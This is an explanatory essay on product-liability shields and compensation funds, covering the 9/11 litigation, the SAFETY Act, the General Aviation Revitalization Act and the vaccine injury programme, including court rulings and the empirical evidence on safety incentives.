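About 70 injured people and bereaved families, along with ten businesses and other property claimants, sued over the hijackings of 11 September 2001. The defendants included United and American Airlines, airport security companies, Boeing and the operators of the World Trade Center. Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the federal trial court in Manhattan let the main claims proceed in *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003).

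The airlines admitted that they owed a duty to their passengers but denied owing one to people on the ground. They argued that they could not have foreseen the attacks, because terrorists had never before used a hijacked plane to destroy a building. Hellerstein replied that the airlines did not have to foresee the exact method or target. They could foresee that a hijacked plane might crash and kill people below, and passenger screening was meant to prevent hijackings.

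The plaintiffs suing Boeing said its cockpit doors were too easy to break through. Boeing answered that the doors met federal requirements and that terrorists were not their intended users. Hellerstein pointed out that by that argument no maker of a door and lock could ever be liable for a break-in. A door's intended user is the person who wants it to stay closed. He left open whether a stronger door would have been a reasonable design, because nobody had yet produced evidence on its cost or drawbacks.

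The plaintiffs had therefore won only the right to discovery and a chance to prove negligence. Later rulings went against some of them. According to a newspaper report quoted by Motley Rice, a law firm for the plaintiffs, Hellerstein decided in 2011 that United and its screening contractor had to show only that they had followed federal aviation safety standards. This gave the airline much more protection than companies usually get from complying with regulations. SDNY Blog's *Judge Hellerstein Rules United Not Liable for World Trade Center Tower 7* describes his ruling that United also owed no duty over the collapse of a neighbouring building.

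### Why the airlines had a duty and the fertiliser makers did not

Hellerstein distinguished the fertiliser cases because fertiliser makers could not control who bought their product or what buyers did to it, while airlines decided who boarded and what they carried. He used the same reasoning to distinguish a 2001 decision in which New York's highest court refused to make gun manufacturers responsible for how criminals obtained their guns.

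Control explains the ruling on the airlines but not the one on Boeing. Boeing had sold its planes years earlier and did not control who boarded them. Like the fertiliser makers, it controlled only the design. The makers' lack of control over customers was a good answer to the claim about dealers but a poor one to the claim about the additive, which would have worked without anyone checking the buyers. A manufacturer loses control of a product when it sells it, much as an AI developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights, the learned numbers that let others run it.

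The outcome of another suit over the 1993 bombing suggests that prior warnings matter. Victims sued the Port Authority for failing to secure the garage. Its police superintendent had reported in 1984 that the public parking areas were open to a car bomb, according to Quimbee's *Nash v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey*. The jury found the Port Authority negligent and more than twice as much to blame as the terrorists. In 2008 an appeals court upheld the verdict, explaining that the issue was whether the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, according to JURIST's *NY appeals court upholds Port Authority negligence verdict in 1993 WTC bombing* (2008). The court said the Port Authority's report had described the vulnerability "with exact prescience", ABC7 New York reported.

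New York's highest court later overturned the result because the Port Authority had been acting in a "governmental capacity", according to ASIS's *Port Authority Immune from Liability for 1993 WTC Bombing* (2012). The immunity had nothing to do with foreseeability. Different judges had therefore treated the same bombing as foreseeable to the building's owner but unforeseeable to the fertiliser's makers.

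The airline and fertiliser cases came out differently mainly because Hellerstein defined the danger broadly, as a hijacked plane crashing, while the fertiliser judges defined it narrowly, as an attack like the one that happened. Past incidents gave the fertiliser makers the clearer warning, because terrorists had already blown up buildings with fertiliser, but nobody had flown a hijacked airliner into one. A warning about one garage is much more specific than a general warning about a chemical, but that difference doesn't explain why the airlines lost their motion.

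The ease of the safeguard does not explain the difference either. The judges in the fertiliser cases were ruling on the complaints alone, so they had to assume that the additive was cheap and effective, and they still dismissed the suits. That assumption may have been wrong, since a National Research Council committee concluded in 1998 that no practical additive had been shown to make the fertiliser non-detonable in all circumstances. The Port Authority might well have lost at trial, but a trial would have tested its claim.

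| Defendant | Control over the attacker | Earlier warning | Missing safeguard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser makers | None after the sale | Fertiliser bombings in the US and abroad | Additive, checks on buyers | Dismissed |
| Airlines | Screened passengers | Earlier hijackings | Better screening | Allowed to proceed, then settled |
| Boeing | None after the sale | Earlier hijackings | Stronger cockpit door | Allowed to proceed |
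| Port Authority, over its garage | Ran the garage | Internal report on that garage | Better garage security | Negligent, but immune as a government body |

The best explanation is probably that keeping dangerous people out was already part of the job for the airlines, Boeing and the Port Authority. Airlines screened passengers, a cockpit door separates pilots from everyone else, and a landlord has to take some care over security. Fertiliser is meant to feed crops, and no law had given its makers a security role. This explanation fits all four outcomes on duty, but it is an uncomfortable rule for mass harm because a company whose product is useful to terrorists can avoid the duty by never taking on the job of stopping them.

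### What happened to fertiliser and aircraft

Kramer's *Explosives*, a US Geological Survey review, reports that after the Oklahoma City bombing, members of Congress proposed compulsory additives, as well as tracers to help police identify an explosive's source. Congress did not make additives compulsory, and ordinary ammonium nitrate stayed on the market. The clearest product change came in 2008, when Honeywell announced a nitrogen fertiliser that was much harder to detonate. Liability is an unlikely explanation, because the announcement came 13 years after the bombing and nearly a decade after the fertiliser makers had won in court.

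Federal regulation of sales has been even slower. CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations*, from the federal agency responsible for the programme, gives the main dates:

- **December 2007.** Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate so as to keep it from terrorists.
- **October 2008.** The department asked for comments on how to do this.
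- **August 2011.** It published a proposed rule.
- **June 2019.** It released a technical report on the proposal and asked for more comments.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* explains that the proposal would require buyers and sellers to register and the government to screen them. CISA's page still calls the programme "proposed" and lists no step after the 2019 notice. There is no sign of a final version almost 19 years after Congress ordered the rule.

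A separate federal programme set security standards for high-risk chemical sites but did not control sales or transfers, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *DHS Setting Up Ammonium Nitrate Regulatory Program* (2008). Congress let that programme lapse in July 2023.

Aviation changed much faster. Within months of the attacks, Congress put the federal government in charge of passenger screening, and in 2002 the Federal Aviation Administration required stronger cockpit doors. Hellerstein had not yet ruled, so his decision cannot explain either change. The failure of the fertiliser suits probably mattered more for safety than a loss for the September 11 plaintiffs would have, because regulators had already acted on aircraft but were doing very little about fertiliser.

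### The airline cap and the victims' fund

Eleven days after the attacks, President George W. Bush signed a law that capped the airlines' total liability at their insurance coverage and sent all lawsuits over the attacks to one federal court in Manhattan. Congress soon extended the cap to aircraft manufacturers, airports and the World Trade Center's owners, but not to the private companies that had screened passengers.

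Victims could instead apply to a compensation fund, which paid them without proof of fault if they gave up their right to sue the airlines and other companies. The fund paid no punitive damages, calculated economic losses by formula, and capped payments for pain and grief at $250,000. It received 2,880 of a possible 2,973 death claims and paid out about $7 billion, according to the ABA Journal.

Of 95 death and injury lawsuits, 92 settled for a total of $500 million, an average of about $5.4 million. The mediator, Sheila Birnbaum, thought bereaved families had "probably" done better by suing than they would have with the fund, but said it was impossible to be sure, according to NYU Law's *9/11 mediator Sheila Birnbaum '65 settles 92 of 95 cases*.

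No jury decided whether the airlines had been negligent. The family of Mark Bavis, a passenger on United Flight 175, did not settle until September 2011, after they had published as much as they could about security failures at Boston's airport and learned that the trial would last only three weeks, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. American Airlines and its insurers later paid the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald $135 million. Hellerstein said this settlement meant there would be no public examination of how the hijackers had got through security, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Final 9/11 airplane lawsuit settles*.

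Claims against the aviation companies originally exceeded $30 billion. *World Events*, an account by American's lead insurer, Global Aerospace, reports that insurers paid less than $2 billion. The cap does not explain the whole gap, because the property owners' own insurance covered much of their loss.

The cap did not exist before the attacks, so it could not have weakened airport security then, but it does affect later incentives. Taxpayers financed the fund, so an airline with poor security contributed no more to it than one with good security. Other companies may also have learned that Congress will limit their losses if a disaster is big enough to threaten an industry. Like a judgment-proof company, a company that expects such a rescue has less reason to prevent the worst disasters.

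### The SAFETY Act

In 2002 Congress passed the SAFETY Act, which created a liability shield that companies have to apply for before an attack. It covers products and services meant to prevent or limit terrorism, such as scanners, software and guards. Its supporters worried that a company would not sell a useful but imperfect detector if lawsuits over one missed bomb could bankrupt it.

The Department of Homeland Security reviews each application and can grant two levels of protection. The lower level, designation, caps the seller's liability for an act of terrorism at an amount of insurance that the department sets, rules out punitive damages and moves the lawsuits to federal court. The higher level, certification, requires a further review of whether the product works as intended and is safe. A certified seller can use a defence that normally protects government contractors. This defence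 can defeat the claim entirely, unless the seller deceived the department or committed wilful misconduct when applying.

This is a safe harbour combined with a cap, for companies that sell safeguards rather than for everyone in a dangerous industry. In principle, a company that developed an effective fertiliser additive could apply, while one that kept selling ordinary fertiliser would gain nothing. But approval can discourage later improvements, because a seller that significantly changes an approved product loses its protection unless the department approves the change.

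The hotel company MGM Resorts tried to extend the shield after the deadliest mass shooting in modern American history. On 1 October 2017 a gunman in its Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on an outdoor music festival. He killed 58 people that night, and two more later died of their wounds. Victims accused MGM of negligence, partly for failing to notice him taking an arsenal up to his room.

In July 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 of the victims, asking federal judges to declare that the SAFETY Act protected it. It did not seek money from them. MGM had no certification under the Act, but the company providing security at the festival, Contemporary Services Corporation, did. MGM argued that the Act allows lawsuits only against the seller of an approved service, so victims could not sue the seller's customers.

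This argument had two obvious problems. First, the department had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, and investigators never found a clear motive, although the Act's definition does not mention motive. Second, the certified guards were working at the festival, while much of the victims' case concerned security inside the hotel. If MGM had won, a business could have gained immunity for its own carelessness by hiring a certified contractor for a different part of the job.

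No judge decided the issue. The lawsuits against survivors caused a public outcry, and in October 2019 MGM agreed to settle. The final amount was $800 million, of which its insurers paid $751 million.

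## Small aircraft: no lawsuits after 18 years

The makers of small aircraft got a liability shield in 1994 after a 16-year slump, whereas airlines got their liability cap within days of a single disaster. American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft (civil aircraft that airlines don't fly) in 1978 and only 928 in 1994, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report from Congress's audit office. Cessna, the largest maker of piston-engined planes, stopped building them in 1986. Its rival Piper was in bankruptcy by 1991, according to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024).

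### How much of the slump did lawsuits cause?

The industry blamed the courts. Its claims and defence costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, according to a study commissioned by the manufacturers' own association. Small planes last for decades, and crash victims could sue over a plane of any age. Rodriguez (2005), in *Tort Reform & GARA*, reports that Cessna spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits in the eight years when it built no piston aircraft. One suit concerned a 47-year-old plane. Beech, the third large manufacturer, reviewed 203 crashes that federal investigators had examined. The investigators had not blamed a defect for any of the crashes, but Beech still spent an average of $530,000 on each claim.

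In 1987 the three companies put their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 for every new aircraft. Tarry and Truitt (1995) explain in *Rhetoric and Reality* why that figure is misleading. The companies divided the yearly cost of claims on all their old planes by the small number of new planes they had built. A company with 100,000 planes in service, $20 million in premiums and 200 new planes would report a cost of $100,000 per new plane. If its sales halved, the figure would double even if there were no more lawsuits than before.

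A company deciding whether to keep building needs to know how much liability one more aircraft adds. Spread over the roughly 200,000 aircraft in the American fleet, the $210 million comes to about $1,000 per aircraft a year, or $30,000 over 30 years before discounting. This estimate is rough because the total includes business aircraft and parts. Still, $30,000 is a lot to add to a single-engine plane that cost an average of $112,000 in 1990, so liability probably drove some buyers away. But Cessna would remain liable for the planes it had already built even if it stopped making new ones.

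Tarry and Truitt think the manufacturers had also built far too many aircraft in the late 1970s. Dealers were buying planes to resell as inflation pushed up prices, and flight schools were stocking up because they expected subsidised training for veterans to end. Then fuel prices jumped, interest rates reached 19%, and the economy shrank. Production had already halved once, between 1966 and 1970. In 1988 the president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which later campaigned for the shield, wrote in a letter that liability judgments were "merely a symptom" of bad business decisions.

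Tarry and Truitt conclude that lawsuits made the slump deeper and perhaps longer but were not its main cause. The timing of Cessna's exit fits this view, because most of the market had already disappeared by then. Yearly sales had fallen to about 2,500 by 1985.

*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) blames liability costs for a 90% fall in sales. It estimates that pilots kept flying older planes as a result, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers also turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Lawsuits can therefore make people less safe by driving new products off the market, a fear that also arose when vaccine makers withdrew. But the size of the estimate depends on the disputed claim that liability costs caused the fall in sales. If recession and overproduction caused much of it, they were also much of the reason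 pilots flew older planes.

### The 18-year limit

President Bill Clinton signed the General Aviation Revitalization Act on 17 August 1994. He wrote in a statement that he expected it to bring back jobs and economic growth (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1994).

The federal *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* covers federally certified aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats, except on scheduled passenger flights. If an accident happens more than 18 years after the manufacturer delivered the plane to its first buyer or a dealer, victims cannot sue the manufacturer. The Act overrides any state law that would give them longer to sue.

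A replacement or added part has its own 18-year limit. If a mechanic fits a new fuel pump to a 30-year-old plane and the pump causes a crash ten years later, the victims can sue the pump's maker, but they cannot sue over the original wing.

The Act has four exceptions:

- **Concealment.** The manufacturer knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or withheld information that it had to report, and the information is causally related to the harm.
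- **People on the ground.** Anyone who was not aboard can still sue.
- **Medical passengers.** So can a passenger who was flying to get emergency treatment.
- **Warranties.** A written warranty can last longer than 18 years.

The concealment exception matters most for safety. Without it, a company that discovered a defect in a 17-year-old model could gain by keeping quiet for a year. Rodriguez describes a suit against Bell Helicopter over a helicopter built in 1976 that crashed in 1998 when part of its tail rotor failed. Bell had earlier asked the FAA to approve less frequent maintenance of that part, without mentioning at least five military crashes linked to it. Because of the exception, a California court let the victims' suit continue.

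Other plaintiffs may find the exception hard to use, because their complaint must include specific facts about the concealment. Those facts are usually in the company's files, which plaintiffs cannot demand until discovery. Even discovery can fail to produce them. In a suit over a fatal Piper crash in Ireland, the company destroyed and altered so much evidence that the judge barred it from contesting liability.

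The exception also penalizes a manufacturer for failing to report a defect, but not for failing to fix one. A manufacturer that reports a defect in an old plane and does nothing more keeps most of its protection, and it is then largely up to the FAA to force a repair.

### Why Congress thought the shield was safe

Congress was willing to rely on the FAA because few products are regulated as closely as aircraft. The FAA approves each design and the manufacturing process before a plane goes on sale. Manufacturers must keep reporting safety problems for as long as the plane flies, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a whole fleet. By Rodriguez's count, a typical plane has also had 18 annual inspections and one to three engine overhauls before the shield applies. Congress reasoned that any defect should have appeared by then. Gun makers had no comparable regulator when they received their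 shield in 2005.

The people giving up the right to sue were also mostly users of the product, and many of them wanted the law because they hoped for cheaper aircraft and better safety equipment. AOPA's president told Congress that 92% of pilots supported it. Congress kept the right to sue for people on the ground because they had not chosen to fly.

That reasoning does not cover ordinary passengers, who lose their rights even if they know nothing about the Act. *A Good Idea Stretched Too Far* (2008), a law review article, describes the frustration of accident victims and argues for changes. Congress has never amended the Act.

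The history of Beech's V-tail Bonanza gives reason to doubt that regulators and time will expose and fix every defect. Tarry and Truitt's account relies largely on an article in a magazine for trial lawyers, so it may favour the plaintiffs. Beech introduced the plane in 1947 and enlarged its tail surfaces a few years later, but did not move the spars that held them on. About 250 of the planes broke up in the air, killing more than 500 people. An otherwise identical model with a conventional tail broke up less than one-twentieth as often.

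A government investigator recommended redesigning Beech's V-tail Bonanza in 1956. Two years later, an internal Beech study put the extra cost of a conventional tail at $1,047 per plane. Beech kept the V-tail, blamed pilots for flying too fast, and won every lawsuit until 1985. That year a jury found that the tail had killed Joseph Beyer, a professional pilot whose Bonanza had broken apart in 1979. Beech fixed the problem only after that verdict and another prominent crash.

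Beyer's plane was 23 years old when it crashed, so the 1994 Act would have barred his family's suit. The concealment exception would probably not have helped them, because government investigators had identified the defect. But a suit over a newer Bonanza with the same tail could have gone ahead, and might eventually have had the same effect.

### Pilots who can no longer sue

A liability shield also gives users more reason to prevent accidents. An owner who expects the manufacturer to pay part of the cost of a crash has less to gain from preventing one, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose an extra inspection costs $800 and reduces expected crash losses by $1,000. If the manufacturer would pay 30% of those losses, the inspection saves the owner only $700, so he skips it. Once he can no longer sue, it saves him the full $1,000, so he has a reason to pay for it. Owners and pilots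 may also have to pay more when an injured passenger sues them, because the manufacturer no longer shares the cost.

This effect is hard to measure because a change in liability usually affects manufacturers too. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) avoided this problem in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* by using the 18-year limit. A manufacturer can do very little about the design of a plane it sold 18 years ago, so if accidents suddenly become less common at that age, the likely reason is that owners and pilots have changed their behaviour.

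In a working paper, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) matched the federal aircraft register to accident records from 1982 to 2003. From more than 210,000 aircraft, they took a random 10,000 that had been in an accident during the period and 10,000 that had not, then weighted the two groups to reflect their true shares of the fleet. This gave them 367,176 observations, each covering one aircraft in one year.

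They then compared planes over and under 18 years old, before and after 1994. A difference between the two groups before the Act could be due to age alone, but a change in that difference afterwards suggests the Act had an effect. They also allowed for each plane's model, year of manufacture, age and use, and for national trends. Gius's study of PLCAA had no such comparison group.

In the published article, losing the right to sue was associated with a 13.6% fall in the probability of an accident, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on Tabarrok's blog Marginal Revolution. In the 2008 version, the fall was 11.2%, or about eight fewer accidents a year for every 10,000 aircraft.

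Several checks in the 2008 version support the result. Planes that turned 18 between 1995 and 2003 showed a similar fall of 11.6%. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if the Act had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 suggested a fall of about 16%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

Helland and Tabarrok also looked for changes in how owners and pilots behaved. Careless pilots crash more often, so planes in accidents are not a representative sample. For most precautions, they therefore relied on accidents that investigators had blamed only on the weather, which should happen to careful and careless pilots alike.

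| Behaviour | Estimated change after losing the right to sue |
|---|---|
| Share of aircraft still in use | Down about 5% |
| Share of flying hours at night | Down about 67% |
| Crew wore seat belts | Up 5 percentage points |
| Pilot filed a flight plan | Up 13 percentage points |
| Aircraft inspected within the past year | Up 14 percentage points |
| Pilot had completed the required two-yearly review | No clear change |

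The figure for night flying is doubtful because the survey behind it covered only two years after the Act. Helland and Tabarrok attribute most of the fall in accidents to modest changes in how much people flew and what kind of flying they did. Their main measure is accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown, so an owner who retires an old plane improves that rate even if no one flies more carefully.

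It is also unclear how many lives the change saved. In the 2008 version, Helland and Tabarrok estimated 58 fewer deaths a year by assuming that deaths fell in line with accidents. But their breakdown of accidents showed a drop only in minor ones, and they gave that result little weight because the drop was so large. In the published version, major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure fell as well. The evidence that users took more care is still fairly good.

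The study measures how carefully people use planes and reveals little about how manufacturers design new ones, because manufacturers had designed every plane in the comparison years before their liability for it ended. Helland and Tabarrok warn that aviation is heavily regulated and that its customers have plenty of safety information, so users of other products might respond differently. The mechanism also depends on users wanting to avoid the accident, so losing the right to sue a fertiliser company would not make a bomber more careful.

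### New aircraft since 1994

The Act left most of the incentive to design safe new aircraft in place. GAO put the average life of a single-engine plane at 28 years, so the shield covers the last 10 years, or just over a third of it. If claims arrive evenly over those 28 years and the company discounts future costs at 5% a year, the shield removes only about a fifth of the liability the company expects when it designs the plane.

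The relief on old planes was much larger. AOPA reported that Piper would be responsible for 80% fewer aircraft. One large manufacturer told GAO that its open lawsuits had dropped from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80 in 2001.

Production recovered quickly at first, tripling to 2,816 aircraft by 2000. Within three years of the Act, Cessna had a new plant and was building its 172 and 182 models again, according to AOPA. The company's chairman had called unlimited exposure to lawsuits the "sole reason" for closing its single-engine production lines, and its return to making these aircraft gives that claim some support. But state and local governments had also offered Cessna free land, tax relief, subsidised training and $20 million in cash.

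Experts consulted by GAO rated the Act the most important cause of the recovery in manufacturing, ahead of the strong economy and the growth of shared ownership of business aircraft. But two of the six came from AOPA and the manufacturers' association, which had both lobbied for the Act.

Supporters had predicted lower prices, but the average price of a new piston aircraft rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999. Manufacturers said they were building more advanced models. The rise also fits Tarry and Truitt's argument that the cost of claims on old planes had never really been a cost of building new ones.

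Sales have never come close to their old peak. Manufacturers shipped 3,230 aeroplanes in 2025, including 1,782 piston models, according to GAMA (2026), their trade association. The total is less than a fifth of the 1978 figure, even though it includes foreign companies. Piston deliveries fell in the first half of 2026, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Business Jets, Turboprops Lift Q2 GA Shipments*. If lawsuits had been the main cause of the collapse, three decades of protection would probably have revived sales more.

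There are some signs of safer design. The trade association told GAO that manufacturers had increased research spending by more than 150% since the Act, and one new model, from Cirrus, came with a parachute for the whole aircraft. NASA was also running a programme to develop technology for small planes, so the shield may not explain all of this progress. The Act gave manufacturers no protection from lawsuits over a new plane during its first 18 years, so these designs don't show how manufacturers would build aircraft if nobody could sue them.

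National accident figures are also inconclusive. In Helland and Tabarrok's data, yearly accidents fell by 42% in the 11 years before the Act and by 25% in the nine years after it. Pilot error causes more than two-thirds of general aviation accidents, so even a large improvement in design could be hard to see in the totals.

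## Vaccines: immunity tied to a compensation fund

Congress gave vaccine makers a liability shield in 1986 because companies facing lawsuits were giving up the product. It shielded the makers of small aircraft eight years later for much the same reason, but for vaccines it also created a fund to pay people who were injured.

*Availability of litigation as a public health tool for firearm injury prevention* (Vernick, Rutkow and Salmon, 2007) compares guns, vaccines and motor vehicles. Its main contrast is that vaccine makers' immunity came with another remedy for the injured, while PLCAA leaves most people injured by guns without compensation. A fund can compensate injured people without giving companies any reason to prevent injuries, and the Supreme Court divided over that possibility in 2011.

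### The whooping cough vaccine

Whooping cough once killed about 4,000 Americans a year, most of them infants. Routine vaccination cut yearly cases from more than 200,000 to about 2,300 and deaths to about 12, according to Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). The standard vaccine, DTP, also protected against diphtheria and tetanus. Its whooping cough component was made of whole killed bacteria, and in the 1970s parents began blaming it for seizures and permanent brain damage.

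Plaintiffs filed nine product-liability suits against makers of the DTP vaccine between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market, and prices rose. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, doctors ran short of vaccine. Makers of other vaccines told Congress that they could barely get insurance and might leave the market too.

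Lederle's figure was its own estimate of what it might owe, so it probably overstates what courts would have awarded. Still, a company can always limit its future losses by ending sales, and withdrawing a vaccine can do more harm than the injuries it causes. The manufacturer pays for the injuries but earns only the price of the dose, while much of the benefit of stopping an epidemic goes to people who never bought a dose. Even perfectly accurate damages could therefore lead a manufacturer to stop selling a vaccine that saves thousands of lives.

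The damages may also have been for harm the vaccine didn't cause. Genetic studies later found that some of the children whose brain damage had been blamed on the vaccine had Dravet syndrome, a severe genetic form of epilepsy.

### How the 1986 Act works

Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, an injured person files a petition against the health secretary, not the manufacturer. A special master at the Court of Federal Claims decides the case. The petitioner does not have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless.

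The Vaccine Injury Table lists the covered vaccines, the injuries associated with each, and how soon the first symptoms should appear. If a petitioner's injury matches the Table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. Anyone whose injury doesn't match has to prove that the vaccine caused it.

The fund pays medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. Families receive $250,000 for a death. *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025) still lists these 1986 amounts, so inflation has cut their value by roughly two-thirds. The fund also pays reasonable lawyers' fees, even for many claims that fail.

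The compensation fund gets its money from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The tax on a dose of measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is therefore $2.25. Manufacturers pay the tax but include it in their prices, so buyers probably bear most of it.

Because the rate is flat, a company that makes its vaccine safer pays the same tax as before. HRSA, the agency that runs the programme, publishes figures that allow a rough estimate of the lost incentive (*Data & Statistics*, 2026). The fund compensated 11,050 of the petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, while manufacturers distributed about 5.65 billion doses. That is about two compensated claims per million doses, although HRSA puts it at about one. Awards averaged about $138,000 in the 2025 fiscal year, so compensated injuries cost roughly 28 cents a dose. If each company's tax matched the compensation paid for its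 own vaccines, halving the injuries would save it about 14 cents a dose.

Petitioners can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but they have to go through the programme first if they want more than $1,000. The Act also limits what they can sue over.

| Claim against the manufacturer | After the 1986 Act |
|---|---|
| Faulty manufacture | Still allowed |
| Inadequate warning | Generally barred if the company followed federal rules and warned the patient or doctor |
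| Defective design | Disputed until 2011 |
| Punitive damages | Generally barred unless the company broke federal rules, committed fraud or wrongfully withheld information |

Few people go on to sue. By 2010, 99.8% of successful petitioners had accepted their awards, according to the Justice Department, and most of those who lost did not sue either.

### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

Hannah Bruesewitz was five months old when she received a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992. Within 24 hours she started having seizures, and she had more than 100 over the next month. Doctors diagnosed a seizure disorder and developmental delay. Her parents petitioned the fund in 1995. The special master rejected their claim in December 2002, although the Act normally allows 240 days for a decision. Her parents then sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

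If a vaccine carried proper warnings, the Act protects its manufacturer from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared." In February 2011 the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that this protection bars every design-defect claim over a covered vaccine's side effects.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a company could avoid any side effect by making a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient, so the word "unavoidable" would protect nobody unless courts took the existing design as given. He also noted that product-liability law recognises defects in manufacture, warnings and design, but the clause mentions only manufacture and warnings. He thought companies were unlikely to return to the market if Congress taxed their vaccines and left them exposed to design suits.

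Breyer agreed, but he thought the wording alone left the question close, and he relied more on the Act's purpose. He pointed out that the people most likely to sue would be those whose claims the programme had already rejected. Juries would then overrule the experts in the cases where juries and experts were most likely to disagree.

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that only some side effects are unavoidable in practice. On her reading, a manufacturer would have to show that no feasible design could have removed the side effect without unduly raising the vaccine's cost or reducing its usefulness. Scalia objected that nobody could say how much extra cost or lost effectiveness was too much.

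Sotomayor's main practical concern was a "regulatory vacuum" in which nobody would be left to make companies improve their vaccines. The FDA judges whether the vaccine a company submits is safe and effective, not whether a better design is available, and it cannot revoke a licence just because a safer design exists. The Act tells the health secretary to promote safer vaccines but puts no such duty on manufacturers. Most childhood vaccines also had only one or two makers, so competition would not force improvements.

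Scalia replied that Congress had provided other ways to improve vaccines, including federal research and mandatory reporting of side effects. The trial judge had been even more optimistic. The Harvard Law Review's case note *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011) quotes his view that the Act provided "an umbrella under which manufacturers would improve the safety of their products".

### Did vaccines get safer under the shield?

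The acellular whooping cough vaccine contains purified parts of the bacterium instead of whole cells, and it causes fewer fevers and seizures than the older whole-cell vaccine (DTP). The FDA approved it for older children in 1991 and for infants in 1996. Wyeth stopped making the old vaccine in 1998, and HRSA records no DTP doses distributed in the United States from 2006 to 2024.

Immunity did not stop this improvement, but the lawsuits may have contributed to it. Before the Act took effect, American companies already had a model to copy, the acellular vaccine Japan introduced in 1981, and the lawsuits gave them a strong motive to copy it. They also could not be sure that the Act barred design claims, and as late as 2008 Georgia's highest court held that it did not bar them all. The switch is therefore weak evidence of how companies behave when they know that nobody can sue over a design.

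Government probably did more than the courts to bring about the switch to acellular vaccines. It sponsored large trials of them in Europe, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then recommended them over the old vaccine. Doctors and public programmes follow such recommendations, so one can end a product's sales within a few years. The CDC also recommended replacing the oral polio vaccine, which contained a weakened live virus that occasionally caused the disease. The United States switched in 2000 to an injected vaccine that could not cause it. In both cases, federal officials filled much of the regulatory vacuum Sotomayor described, although no law required them to.

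American infants got the acellular vaccine 15 years after Japan introduced it. A successful lawsuit over the older vaccine's design might have shortened that delay, but the FDA would still have required trials. Hannah received her dose four years before the FDA approved any acellular vaccine for infants, so a jury would have had to decide whether Lederle should have developed one sooner.

The jury would also have seen an injured child but none of the children the vaccine had protected. Scalia warned that the safest design is not always the best, because a company can often make a product a little safer by making it less effective. The acellular vaccine roughly fits that description, since its protection fades sooner.

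Families have filed 3,986 petitions over DTP and 889 over the acellular vaccines for young children. The difference is weaker evidence of a safer product than it appears, because the DTP total includes many claims filed in 1990 and 1991 over much older vaccinations. HRSA also doesn't report how many DTP doses that total covers.

Safety monitoring has worked best when a vaccine has a new and unusual side effect. The 1986 Act led to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of health problems after vaccination. These reports cannot establish that a vaccine caused a problem, but they can prompt a proper study. In 1999, reports of bowel obstruction led the CDC to suspend its recommendation of a new rotavirus vaccine within a year of approval, and Wyeth withdrew it. A lawsuit would have taken far longer. But VAERS is much less useful when the side effect is familiar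 and doctors accept it because they have no better vaccine.

The shield more clearly succeeded in keeping vaccines on sale. The feared exodus of manufacturers did not happen, but competition did not return either. By 2010, most routine childhood vaccines still had only one or two makers.

### What the fund has paid

By 1 August 2026, people had filed more than 30,000 petitions with the fund. It had compensated 13,310 of them, dismissed 13,360 and spent about $5.6 billion. An award does not always mean that a vaccine caused the injury, since about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government had not concluded that it did.

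More than 4,300 of the dismissals came in 2011 and 2012. Most were probably among the roughly 5,000 petitions that blamed vaccines for autism, a theory that special masters rejected in every test case they had decided by 2011. Recent petitioners have done much better. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) counts 1,713 decisions between June 2024 and November 2025, about 85% of which ended in compensation. Congress designed the programme for children, but adults filed 94% of the new petitions, mostly over flu vaccines.

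A typical case takes two to three years. Rizek maintains that this is faster than other tort claims, but it is several times the 240 days Congress intended. The fund held $4.7 billion in November 2025, enough for more than 20 years of payments at the latest rate, so a shortage of money does not explain the delay.

The programme is much cheaper to use than a court. It has paid claimants' lawyers about 13 cents for each dollar victims received. Polinsky and Shavell put the legal costs of ordinary product-liability suits at more than a dollar for each dollar victims receive, although their figure also covers the defendants' lawyers.

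A separate fund for emergency products, including COVID-19 vaccines, has been far less generous. The companies behind those products have almost complete immunity. According to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), this fund had decided 8,004 claims by June 2026 and paid 90 of them. Some claimants failed to send the required medical records, so the low rate partly reflects weak or incomplete claims. Even so, a fund does not guarantee injured people a realistic alternative to suing.

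Other countries have created funds without taking away the right to sue. *Global landscape analysis of no-fault compensation programmes for vaccine injuries* (Mungwira, Guillard and colleagues, 2020) found such programmes in 25 countries. Most let injured people claim from the fund or sue, but not both at once. Congress could have set up the American fund without barring design claims, but the fund alone might not have kept Lederle in the market.

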